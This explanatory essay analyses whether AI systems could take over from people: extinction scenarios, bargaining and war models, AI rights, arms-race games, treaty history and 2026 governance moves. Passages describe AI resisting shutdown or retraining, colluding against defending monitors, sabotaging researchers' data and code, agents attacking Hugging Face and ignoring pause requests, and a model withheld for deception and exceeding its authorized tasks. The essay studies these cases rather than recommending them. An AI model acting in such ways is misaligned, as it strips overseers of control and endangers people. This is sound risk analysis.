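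Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease came closer to threatening extinction, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The RAND researchers thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but an AI would still have to get to communities that had isolated themselves. They could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and did not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

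The climate scenario was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic the world produces each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat but was unsure what AI would contribute to it.

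The team concluded that in any of these scenarios, an AI would need to aim for human extinction, control the relevant physical systems, win human help while hiding its plan, and be able to carry on without people. The last requirement is a serious obstacle because hunting down the survivors would take time, and once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down", in the researchers' words, quoted by The Sociable.

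The study is good evidence that killing everyone would be very hard. It is much weaker evidence about a takeover, because rulers do not usually kill the people they rule. The Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940, a country of 9 million that surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The Observatory also objects that an AI far cleverer than the researchers might find a fourth method. It might, but no study could rule out methods that nobody has thought of.

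The Dutch example is less worrying than the ratio makes it seem. The bombing followed days of fighting against an invading army, and German soldiers and officials stayed to enforce the surrender. The Dutch government carried on from London, and the occupation ended five years later because other countries had kept fighting. To avoid being reversed in the same way, a machine takeover would have to hold everywhere and permanently.

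An AI that needs human workers has a reason to keep them alive, which makes extinction less likely but does not rule out domination. The workers would also have some leverage, because the AI would have to indefinitely pay, deceive or frighten the people who keep its power on. They could defeat it by stopping work together, if they knew what was happening and could agree.

That leverage would disappear if robots could do all the work, including making more robots. If such robots doubled in number every year, a million would become about a billion in ten years. But the supply of every input would have to double too. If people still made the chips, or the bearings in the robots' joints, they could halt the growth by withholding them. The number of robots therefore matters less than whether any essential job still needs people. In December 2026, a great many essential jobs still do. Vermeer and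 colleagues thought it plausible that a generally capable robot could exist in the near future, but one such robot would still be a long way from an economy that runs without people.

### Machines on people's side

People would also have machines to help them. Andrew made this objection to Warwick in 1999, and it has become more practical since, because companies now use AI to look for intruders and monitor other AI systems. These defending systems would give less protection if they failed for the same reasons as the systems they were defending against.

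Suppose ten AI systems guard a power grid, and each has a 10% chance of missing an attack. If their failures are independent, all ten will miss only one attack in ten billion. If they are copies of one model, an attack that gets past one will probably get past the others, and the chance that all ten fail stays close to 10%. Real defences fall between these extremes, probably nearer the second, because a few companies supply most of the leading models.

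The defenders could also join the attacker. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that AI systems may find it easier than people to act together. He suggests that they might reveal their code to one another, so that each could check what the other planned to do. This works only if the systems can understand each other's code, which may be difficult. An AI dealing with an exact copy of itself could also partly predict the copy's choices. Vaid's experiments on the spread of cheating suggest that AI systems can collude without either method.

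Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, proposes making it harder for AI systems to collude by building them with many different designs, so that they think in different ways. His paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* borrows an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty faces one man with six bullets. The mob can overpower him only if its members coordinate. Using more designs would probably raise the chance that at least one system goes wrong, but lower the chance that all of them do. That tradeoff helps anyone trying to prevent a takeover, because a lone rebel system would face all the others.

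### Why an AI might fear its own successor

An AI far more capable than all its opponents might overcome every obstacle described so far. The usual account is that such an AI would arise by repeatedly improving itself, using each gain in ability to make the next, and would soon surpass everyone else. Salib argues that an AI able to improve itself this way would often have a good reason not to.

He imagines an AI that was trained to make paper clips and learned to value bending metal. It trains a more capable AI with the same scoring. The new AI discovers that casting clips is more efficient, and learns to value casting. It now competes with the first AI for metal, and does so more effectively. The first AI has made the mistake that people fear making when they build machines smarter than themselves.

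Giving the successor the same score does not solve this problem, because goal misgeneralization can still leave it with different aims. Exact copies may not solve it either, because they would be rivals if each cared only about the metal it bends itself. Moving to faster hardware would be safer for the AI, but it might have to build a chip factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing.

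Whether an AI would hold back from improving AI depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving AI, and giving an improved AI the right aims (usually called alignment). Salib expects an AI to gain them in that order, because most people can understand the danger, a small number can improve the best systems, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI at about human level would then stop and work on alignment, which would give people a chance to solve it first. In most of the other orders, alignment is easier than it looks, and people would probably solve it too.

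This is a good reason to doubt that self-improvement is automatic. It is a much weaker reason to expect progress to level off at human level, as Salib predicted it would "if AIs have their way", because people improve AI whatever the AI would prefer. By December 2026, systems that can explain the danger were doing a growing share of the research that leads to their successors. They do this because people tell them to, so their behavior is poor evidence of what a system with firm aims of its own would choose. But it does show that a system can describe a risk without acting on it. An AI that expects people to replace it anyway also has less to lose from building a risky successor.

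Salib's safer future would have its own dangers. He thinks AIs might try to stop people from building stronger rivals, for example by corrupting researchers' data and adding bugs to their code. Such sabotage might delay a takeover, but it would be an active loss of control.

### The bargaining model of war

If AI stayed near human strength for a time, neither side could be sure of winning a war. Goldstein analyses this case with the bargaining model, which political scientists use to explain why states settle most disputes without fighting. War destroys things that both sides want, so some way of dividing them should leave both better off than fighting.

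Suppose machines and people both want a prize worth 100, such as control over land, energy and computing power. The machines have a 60% chance of winning it all in a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, war would leave the machines with 60 − 10 = 50 and people with 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful split that gives the machines between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both sides than war. The range is 20 wide because peace avoids a loss of 10 on each side.

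Now suppose everyone expects the machines' chance of winning to rise to 90%. A war would then be worth 90 − 10 = 80 to them, so they could demand at least 80 and leave people with at most 20. People can expect 30 if they fight today, so they may prefer to fight now, although a permanent split of 60 to 40 would be better for both sides. The machines could promise never to ask for more than 60, but nothing would force them to keep that promise once they were stronger. If the machines expected people to attack, they might strike first.

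Some historians explain the First World War this way, as a German attempt to stop Russia from growing stronger. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason. Goldstein thinks AI could produce unusually dangerous shifts in power because its abilities sometimes jump suddenly. Rivals may be able to adjust their bargain when power changes gradually, but a jump leaves them no time to do so.

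Some bargains between people and machines would shift the balance of power. The machines would be weaker from then on if they accepted a working off switch, and would grow stronger if people let them improve themselves. Compromise is hard in such cases because even a limited right to self-improvement changes what each side can demand next.

### Poor information about strength

War can also break out when the two sides disagree about who would win. In the example, suppose the machines put their chance of winning at 75%, while people put the machines' chance at 45% and their own at 55%. If each side loses 10 by fighting, the machines expect 65 from a war and people expect 45. No division of 100 can satisfy both, because together they expect 110. A bargain is possible as long as the machines' estimate of their own chance exceeds people's estimate of it by no more than 20 percentage points.

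Goldstein thinks larger disagreements are likely. Developers test AI systems, but nobody knows how to use the scores to estimate the chance of winning a war. No war of this kind has ever been fought. It might be mostly about control of networks and involve weapons that nobody has used before, and germs would not harm computers. AI systems can also behave unexpectedly in new situations, and their developers have limited insight into how they reach decisions.

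All this makes the outcome hard to predict, but the two sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein argues that they may disagree because people and AI may analyse the same evidence differently, and people are likely to be overconfident. Someone who thinks AI can never be more than an obedient tool will put humanity's chance of victory at 100% and see no reason to negotiate. Both sides would also have a reason to bluff, and uncertainty about what AI can do would make bluffs harder to expose.

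This is his most useful argument, because part of the remedy, better measurement of what AI systems can do, is available now and would help even if no machine ever wanted a war. Measurement has limits, since a system that expects to fight has a reason to hide its abilities.

### Keeping a war limited

Enemies often refrain from doing their worst, for example by not using nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 of the prize if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight an all-out one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice for a side only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same.

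Schelling argued that enemies form such expectations around obvious dividing lines, such as a coast, a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. These lines work best when both sides have something similar to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in exchange for the safety of their own, and their data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, to create a clear border. This might make a war easier to contain, but it would also give the machines a secure base, so it makes sense only if some conflict is coming anyway.

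He lists other possible causes more briefly. Machines could force people to decide too quickly, which leads to errors. Politicians could blame AI for lost jobs and start a conflict to distract voters. Some scholars think Argentina's rulers started the 1982 Falklands conflict to distract the public.

### Where the model stops working

A bargain needs someone who can agree to it and make the rest comply. Goldstein imagines AI systems gradually developing a government by organizing strikes, pooling money in cryptocurrencies, forming their own police and eventually collecting taxes. He points out that they could fight without one, as guerrillas do in civil wars. But it is hard to make peace with guerrillas who have no leaders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes ignored one another's requests to pause, so they could hardly have kept a treaty.

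Goldstein limits his analysis to AI of roughly human power, since people do not bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill. Suppose much stronger machines were certain to win a war over something worth 100 and would lose only 1 by fighting. They would expect to gain 99 from the war, so they could demand at least that much without one. People would expect to lose everything and another 10 from the fighting, so they would do better to accept the demand. The model therefore predicts peace in this case, but the machines would have taken over.

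### Rights for AI as a way to peace

One of Goldstein's proposals for preventing war is to make peace more valuable through trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that sufficiently capable AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them. Companies already have these rights without being human. Salib and Goldstein leave out political rights, which they think are probably unnecessary, although Goldstein favours letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions in the paper on war.

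The argument starts with current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A system whose goals overlap 40% with its developer's is worth less than one whose goals overlap 80%, so the developer has a reason to shut the first one down or retrain it. The AI has a reason to resist, because either would stop it from achieving its goals. If it does resist, the state will help the developer stop it. The two sides are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by striking first and as hard as it can, even though both would be better off leaving each other alone.

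Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because a system that already expects to be shut down has little left to lose. A legal right not to be shut down would not be enough either, because people would give something up and get nothing back, and the AI could not count on them to honour the right as its abilities grew. A contract between the two sides not to destroy each other would be worthless, since no court would survive a serious breach to enforce it.

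Courts can enforce small deals, though. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview, Salib gives the example of people trading computing time to an AI for a treatment for one kind of cancer. If either side cheats, the other can sue, and both can carry on. Both sides gain from each deal and can make another the next day, but a war would end the trade permanently. Salib argues that, over a long enough period, the trade becomes worth more than winning the war.

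Daniel Filan, the interviewer, suggested that a good reputation might be enough to keep traders honest. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot in ordinary business but said that it depends on law. At present, an AI's owner could take any savings the AI built up.

Trade could also solve the problem created by the machines' growing strength. In the earlier example, machines with a 90% chance of victory expect 80 from a war. If peace gives them 60, they do better by keeping the peace when future trade with people is worth another 25, but by fighting when it is worth only 10. Whether trade prevents a war therefore depends on how much people can offer.

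Salib and Goldstein think people could have something to offer even if AI became better at every job, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or make 100 repairs, while a person can produce 1 design or make 10 repairs. To make 10 repairs itself, the AI has to give up 10 designs, while the person has to give up only 1. Both gain if the AI trades the person more than 1 design but fewer than 10 for making those repairs.

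Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from a trade, but not that people can live on what they earn. It also assumes that the AI cannot get more by taking the person's land and electricity to run another machine, which would make 100 repairs in the same hour. As machines become cheaper to build, taking becomes more attractive than trading, so the people who most need trade to protect them may have the least to offer.

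The historical evidence for peace through trade is mixed. Salib and Goldstein suggest that economic ties may be why interdependent countries fight each other less. But Germany was Russia's largest trading partner when the two went to war in 1914, and fear of a shift in power seems to have outweighed the prospect of losing that trade.

Letting AI systems make contracts and earn wages would also raise practical difficulties. A contract needs an identifiable party, and it is unclear who would own the earnings of a thousand copies of one model, or whether a retrained model would still be bound by its old promises. Companies would have less reason to spend billions on a system that could keep its own wages.

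Another objection is that AI systems would use their rights to become rich and powerful, and then turn on people. Salib and Goldstein consider this less likely than it sounds, because the same rights make peace more profitable. Courts could also fine an AI that owns property for fraud or violence, as they fine companies. They acknowledge that the rights are "not a panacea" and that a catastrophic conflict could still happen.

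Their reply addresses the danger of war better than the danger of takeover. An AI that can buy what it wants has less reason to fight for it. But if AI systems outcompeted people in one market after another and kept the profits, they could end up owning most of the economy without breaking a contract. People would then have lost control without a war, much as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

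## Whether people can stop or redirect the trend

A revolt would not be inevitable if people could prevent it, even if machines had a motive to take power and the ability to win. Writers who think people could not prevent it usually rely on technological determinism. Middlebury College's *Technological Determinism* describes a strong form of this view, in which technology follows a predictable path beyond cultural or political influence and organizes society in a way that develops technology further.

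The path of technology is somewhat predictable. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so it would probably have arrived at about that time even if one of them had given up. But people can still choose what to do with an invention once it exists. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Italy closed its own after a referendum in 1987.

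Dotson (2015) examines the social causes of the belief that a technology is unavoidable, along with the undemocratic slant that critics have long seen in technological determinism. Believing that a technology is unavoidable can help make it so, because voters who think nothing can stop it have no reason to demand limits.

### How competition narrows the choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave the theory a more careful form in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). His version explains the spread of useful technologies by military and economic competition, without assuming that technology has a logic of its own. People are free to refuse a technology, but a country that refuses may lose a war to one that accepts, and a firm that refuses may lose its customers. Those who refuse either disappear or change their minds, so eventually nearly everyone left is using the technology.

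How strong this effect looks depends on the scale. Someone who studies one company over ten years will find many real choices, such as which machines to buy and who should run them, but someone who compares whole civilizations over centuries will see far fewer possible paths, because competition has had time to eliminate the others. Dafoe thinks both observers can be right.

Japan's experience with guns fits his account. Japanese armies used them in large numbers in the late sixteenth century. After the civil wars ended and the country largely closed itself to foreigners, its rulers restricted gunmaking, and the weapons hardly improved for two centuries. This did Japan little harm because it had no rival close at hand. After American warships arrived in 1853, the country rearmed within a generation.

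Competition, the mechanism Dafoe describes, is a good reason to expect armies to automate, since jamming, speed and shortages of soldiers all make autonomy useful. It is a much weaker reason to expect a takeover, because it favours machines that help their owners win over machines that turn on them. However, competition favours whatever works in the next battle or financial quarter, so it cannot weed out a system whose faults appear only after everyone has adopted it.

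The mechanism also assumes that rivals cannot agree to hold back together.

### The arms race as a game

Suppose two hostile countries must each decide whether to fully automate their armed forces. If both hold back, each scores 3. If both automate, each scores 2, because neither gains an advantage and both are less safe. If only one automates, it scores 4 and its rival scores 1.

West does better by automating, whatever East does. If East holds back, West gets 4 instead of 3. If East automates, West gets 2 instead of 1. East reasons the same way, so both automate and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. This prisoner's dilemma explains how an arms race can happen even if nobody wants one.

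Now suppose a treaty takes 2 away from any country that inspectors catch automating, and that they catch every cheat.

| West | East | Results without a penalty (West, East) | Results with a penalty of 2 (West, East) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Automates | Holds back | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Holds back | Automates | 1, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Automates | Automates | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

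If East holds back, West now gets 3 by holding back and 2 by automating. If East automates, West gets 1 by holding back and 0 by automating. Holding back is now the better choice in both cases, even though neither country trusts the other more than before.

Whether a penalty deters a country from automating depends on how often inspectors catch cheating. Automating raises a country's payoff by 1 whatever its rival does, so a penalty of 2 works only if inspectors catch more than half of violations. If they caught one in four, the penalty would have to be more than 4.

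Someone also has to impose the penalty. Trade sanctions hurt the countries that impose them as well, and the United States, Russia and China can each veto UN Security Council measures against themselves. But rivals can sometimes punish each other without outside help. If both hold back until one cheats, and both then automate for good, the cheater gains 1 in the round when it cheats (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). Cheating then leaves it worse off on average, as long as the chance of another round is always above 50%.

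That threat does little to deter a government that expects the first country to cheat to win outright. Some strategists think the first country to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could dominate the others permanently. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who feared falling behind might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control.

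However, the payoff of 4 for automating alone assumes that the machines keep obeying. If a country thought the danger of automation was equivalent to a loss of 1.5, it would expect only 2.5 from automating alone and 0.5 if both countries automated. It would then prefer restraint even without a treaty. Convincing governments that the danger is real can therefore reduce the need for inspectors, but only where governments are willing to listen.

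Agreements also become harder to keep as more parties can break them. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects trying to build artificial general intelligence. If each had an independent 1% chance of ignoring a ban, there would be about a 52% chance that at least one would ignore it. But most of those projects had no prospect of building a leading system, and a ban needs to hold only among projects that could build one.

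### What earlier bans needed

Countries have tried several times to refuse a useful weapon or technique. In most of the successful cases, either they had little temptation to cheat or there was a good way to catch those that did.

In 1995 countries agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States and China had both been developing such weapons, so the ban stopped something that was technically feasible. But armies gave up little, since they already had many other ways to disable soldiers and could keep using lasers to measure distances or guide bombs. Autonomy is far more useful to them. It is also harder to define, because a drone that waits for a human veto may look exactly like one that does not, while a blinding laser is physically different from a rangefinder.

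Biological weapons are a closer match. Kritski and Almeida (2026) point out in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that the 1972 convention forbids countries to develop, produce, acquire, transfer, stockpile or use them. The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

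The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a great power can break a ban for two decades without facing much of a penalty. Software is at least as easy to hide as a germ, and programmers who write an image-recognition program for farm machinery could adapt it for a weapon. Yet the ban also did some good. Most countries never built biological weapons, the United States gave up its own before the convention existed, and no army has used them on a large scale since.

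Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for determinism to explain, because few weapons have offered so large an advantage. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine do. The number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Treaties helped, as did American promises to defend allies that did not build their own.

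Nuclear arms control was also easier because making bomb fuel takes scarce materials and large plants that inspectors can visit, and because analysts can count missile silos in satellite images. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are often badly wrong. They also warn against taking too much comfort from the nuclear record, since the absence of a nuclear war so far has made governments complacent about the risk of one.

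Human cloning is the clearest case outside war of people refusing a technology. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce a baby, and nobody has shown that a cloned baby has been born. But there was little temptation to clone people, because it was dangerous for mother and child, offered almost no profit and disgusted most people. AI, by contrast, is among the most profitable technologies in the world. One determined person can also break a strong taboo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sent him to prison for three years.

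The comparison with software depends on which software a ban would cover. Inspectors could not find every copy of a program like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone, just as they could not search every freezer for anthrax. Training a leading AI model is more like making bomb fuel. It takes thousands of specialized chips, many of them made in Taiwan, and buildings that use as much electricity as a town, all of which a government could count.

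This advantage may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A limit on computing power would therefore only delay superintelligence, but the delay might be enough if researchers used it to make the systems safer.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that produced the ban on blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations on binding rules at the 2021 review conference. The conference instead agreed to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures, and scheduled ten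 days of meetings for the following year.

Support for a treaty then grew. Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries in favour of new law in 2021, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots now counts about 130. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported in August that over 70 countries were ready to start negotiating. In September, a group of government experts finished a set of possible elements for an agreement, but Human Rights Watch (2026) called the final report significantly watered down. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

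The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted it to start negotiations on binding rules. The United States had proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding document, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, which compares several news reports.

Russia began by objecting to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, which pushed much of the week's discussion behind closed doors. The talks ran past their Friday deadline, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. One diplomat said that only a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations, but Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and thought others were hiding behind Russia.

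The 128 member countries in UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, after some delegations rejected the word "negotiate". Experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to A News, so a treaty remains possible but has not been promised. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes campaigners who called it a watered-down mandate.

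Supporters and opponents of binding rules are less clearly divided than the campaigners suggest. The Guardian listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. However, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) placed France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. China and Ukraine expressed some support for a new protocol, according to RBC-Ukraine. In 2021 China wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, which would have left it free to develop them.

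The 2026 mandate is firmer than the 2021 one because it specifies a product and a deadline. It is still a poor result for a process in its thirteenth year, and the consensus rule will apply again in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the UN, as countries tired of waiting did with the 1997 landmine treaty, or in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2022) recommends either route. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in one of the Assembly's committees to negotiate an instrument. A treaty without the main military powers would mostly bind countries that were not going to build many of these weapons. It might still have some influence. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but it gradually stopped laying mines and reduced its stockpile.

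But the landmine treaty has also lost members. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. Dafoe's mechanism predicts this, because states face renewed pressure to rearm when a neighbour becomes dangerous again.

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would do little to prevent a revolt that starts in a computer network, because it would cover drones and missiles but not an AI agent that breaks into servers.

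### Restraint among AI companies

Companies that build general-purpose AI face a similar game. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes their competition on safety as a collective action problem, in which each company believes it should defect although all would gain from cooperating. One answer is the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building general AI first. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, so other companies can't rely on the promise much.

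On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, AI company employees published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of a real risk that AI development will speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

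The open letter soon had nearly 1,400 signatures. Platformer lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the heads of research at several competing companies among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, previously a leading advocate of faster development, said the attack had made OpenAI pause its own model training and that the world might have to pace AI.

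In the game, a company that stops alone gets 1 while its rivals get 4, which explains why people who could slow down their own companies would ask a government for help. If a regulator can detect and punish any company that carries on, all of them can stop. OpenAI later called for an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. This doesn't prove that the companies would accept a particular limit once it began to cost them money.

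OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is better evidence because it required a sacrifice. The company had planned to release the model in October but held it back because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. A strict determinist would not expect a company to give up a product voluntarily amid fierce competition.

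OpenAI gave up little by holding the model back, though, since it released another, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision may also have been good business, because customers dislike software that deceives them. And withholding a model does not make it safe, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity to measure progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty about the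 next word is roughly the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words.

A shared measure would help with detection, since companies cannot keep to a limit that each calculates differently. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning (training by scored attempts), but he published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. As of early December, the companies have a proposal and have begun to argue about the measure, but they have not reached an agreement.

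### Laws in the United States

A national government can detect and punish violations by companies on its own territory, but no authority can do the same among nations. Among American states, California and New York already require the largest AI developers to disclose safety information, and Illinois has passed a bill under which auditors check whether a company follows its own safety plan. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), issued by the lawmakers behind three state laws, calls recent reports of AI agents hacking real companies a "warning shot".

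Congress has been slower. An earlier federal bill would have required developers to hire licensed auditors to judge whether their safety measures were good enough, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The bill did not require companies to follow the auditors' advice.

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had made three stronger proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no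 binding federal safety standards.

None of these is law, and any of them would normally need President Trump's signature. He has played down calls for a slowdown and written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Evaluators inside a company would be the closest equivalent so far to the inspectors in the game, but they would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any single model being dangerous.

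### The United States and China

American officials often argue that domestic limits on AI would give China the lead. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build general AI first. Kritski and Almeida find that Washington and Beijing each worry that holding back would help the other.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were, at least in public, and neither country has imposed the secrecy of the early nuclear age. The United States has even loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States created most of the story of a race. Technology companies have done much of the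 lobbying, and they gain from it.

A false belief about a rival's plans could still start a race to automate. In the game, West automates if it expects East to, which then gives East a reason to do the same.

American and Chinese officials resumed discussions on AI in May 2026. In November, American officials said that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons at a summit of Pacific countries, according to RBC-Ukraine, although the United States still declined to support a binding treaty. Two years earlier, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such statements are easy to make and nearly impossible to check, but early nuclear agreements also began with modest steps, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

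Joint safety research would require less of both sides than a limit on what they build. Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if other plans fail, because whoever reaches superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to control it. In the game, joint research makes automation less dangerous without requiring either country to trust the other. But it could backfire if each government felt safer and therefore moved faster.

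### The case against restraint

Some opponents of binding rules on autonomous weapons think such rules would do harm. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, summarized by the Bulgarian news site Vesti, the United States argued that the laws of war already apply to these weapons. It said that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. It also argued that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that American officials feared a treaty would hold back useful, even life-saving, technology in the countries that complied.

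A weapon that can recognize and avoid an ambulance would be better than one that cannot, and a ban that only careful countries obeyed would leave careless ones better armed. But the main proposals are narrower than a general ban. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). A ship's missile defence could remain legal under such rules. Non-binding rules can be adopted quickly, but a government can drop them just as fast.

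Others want their own country to race because they take the danger seriously. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a healthy lead and then use part of it to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that the US government would use the time for safety. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator in the United States. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on restraint too, since the leading country has to slow down just when going faster is most tempting.

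Investors have objected that talk of a slowdown is regulatory capture, an attempt by the leading companies to get rules that keep smaller rivals out. The suspicion is reasonable, because a freeze would protect whoever was ahead, but rules that apply only to the most capable models would mostly burden the leaders themselves.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that drastic limits on AI are unnecessary. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because they had to reorganize their buildings and their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations, laws and habits to slow the spread of AI in the same way, even if the models improve quickly.

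Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism and think people can stay in control through familiar means such as audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and automatic cut-offs when something goes wrong. They expect more people's jobs to consist of directing and checking machines as machines do more of the work. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think would be hard to enforce and would make society depend on a handful of companies. They would rather make society more resilient to mistakes and attacks.

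Their later statements are more cautious than the essay's title suggests. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with forecasters who expect AI to overtake people much sooner. The two groups agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems and that governments should watch for a secret, very rapid increase in AI capabilities. They also agreed that a much stronger general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

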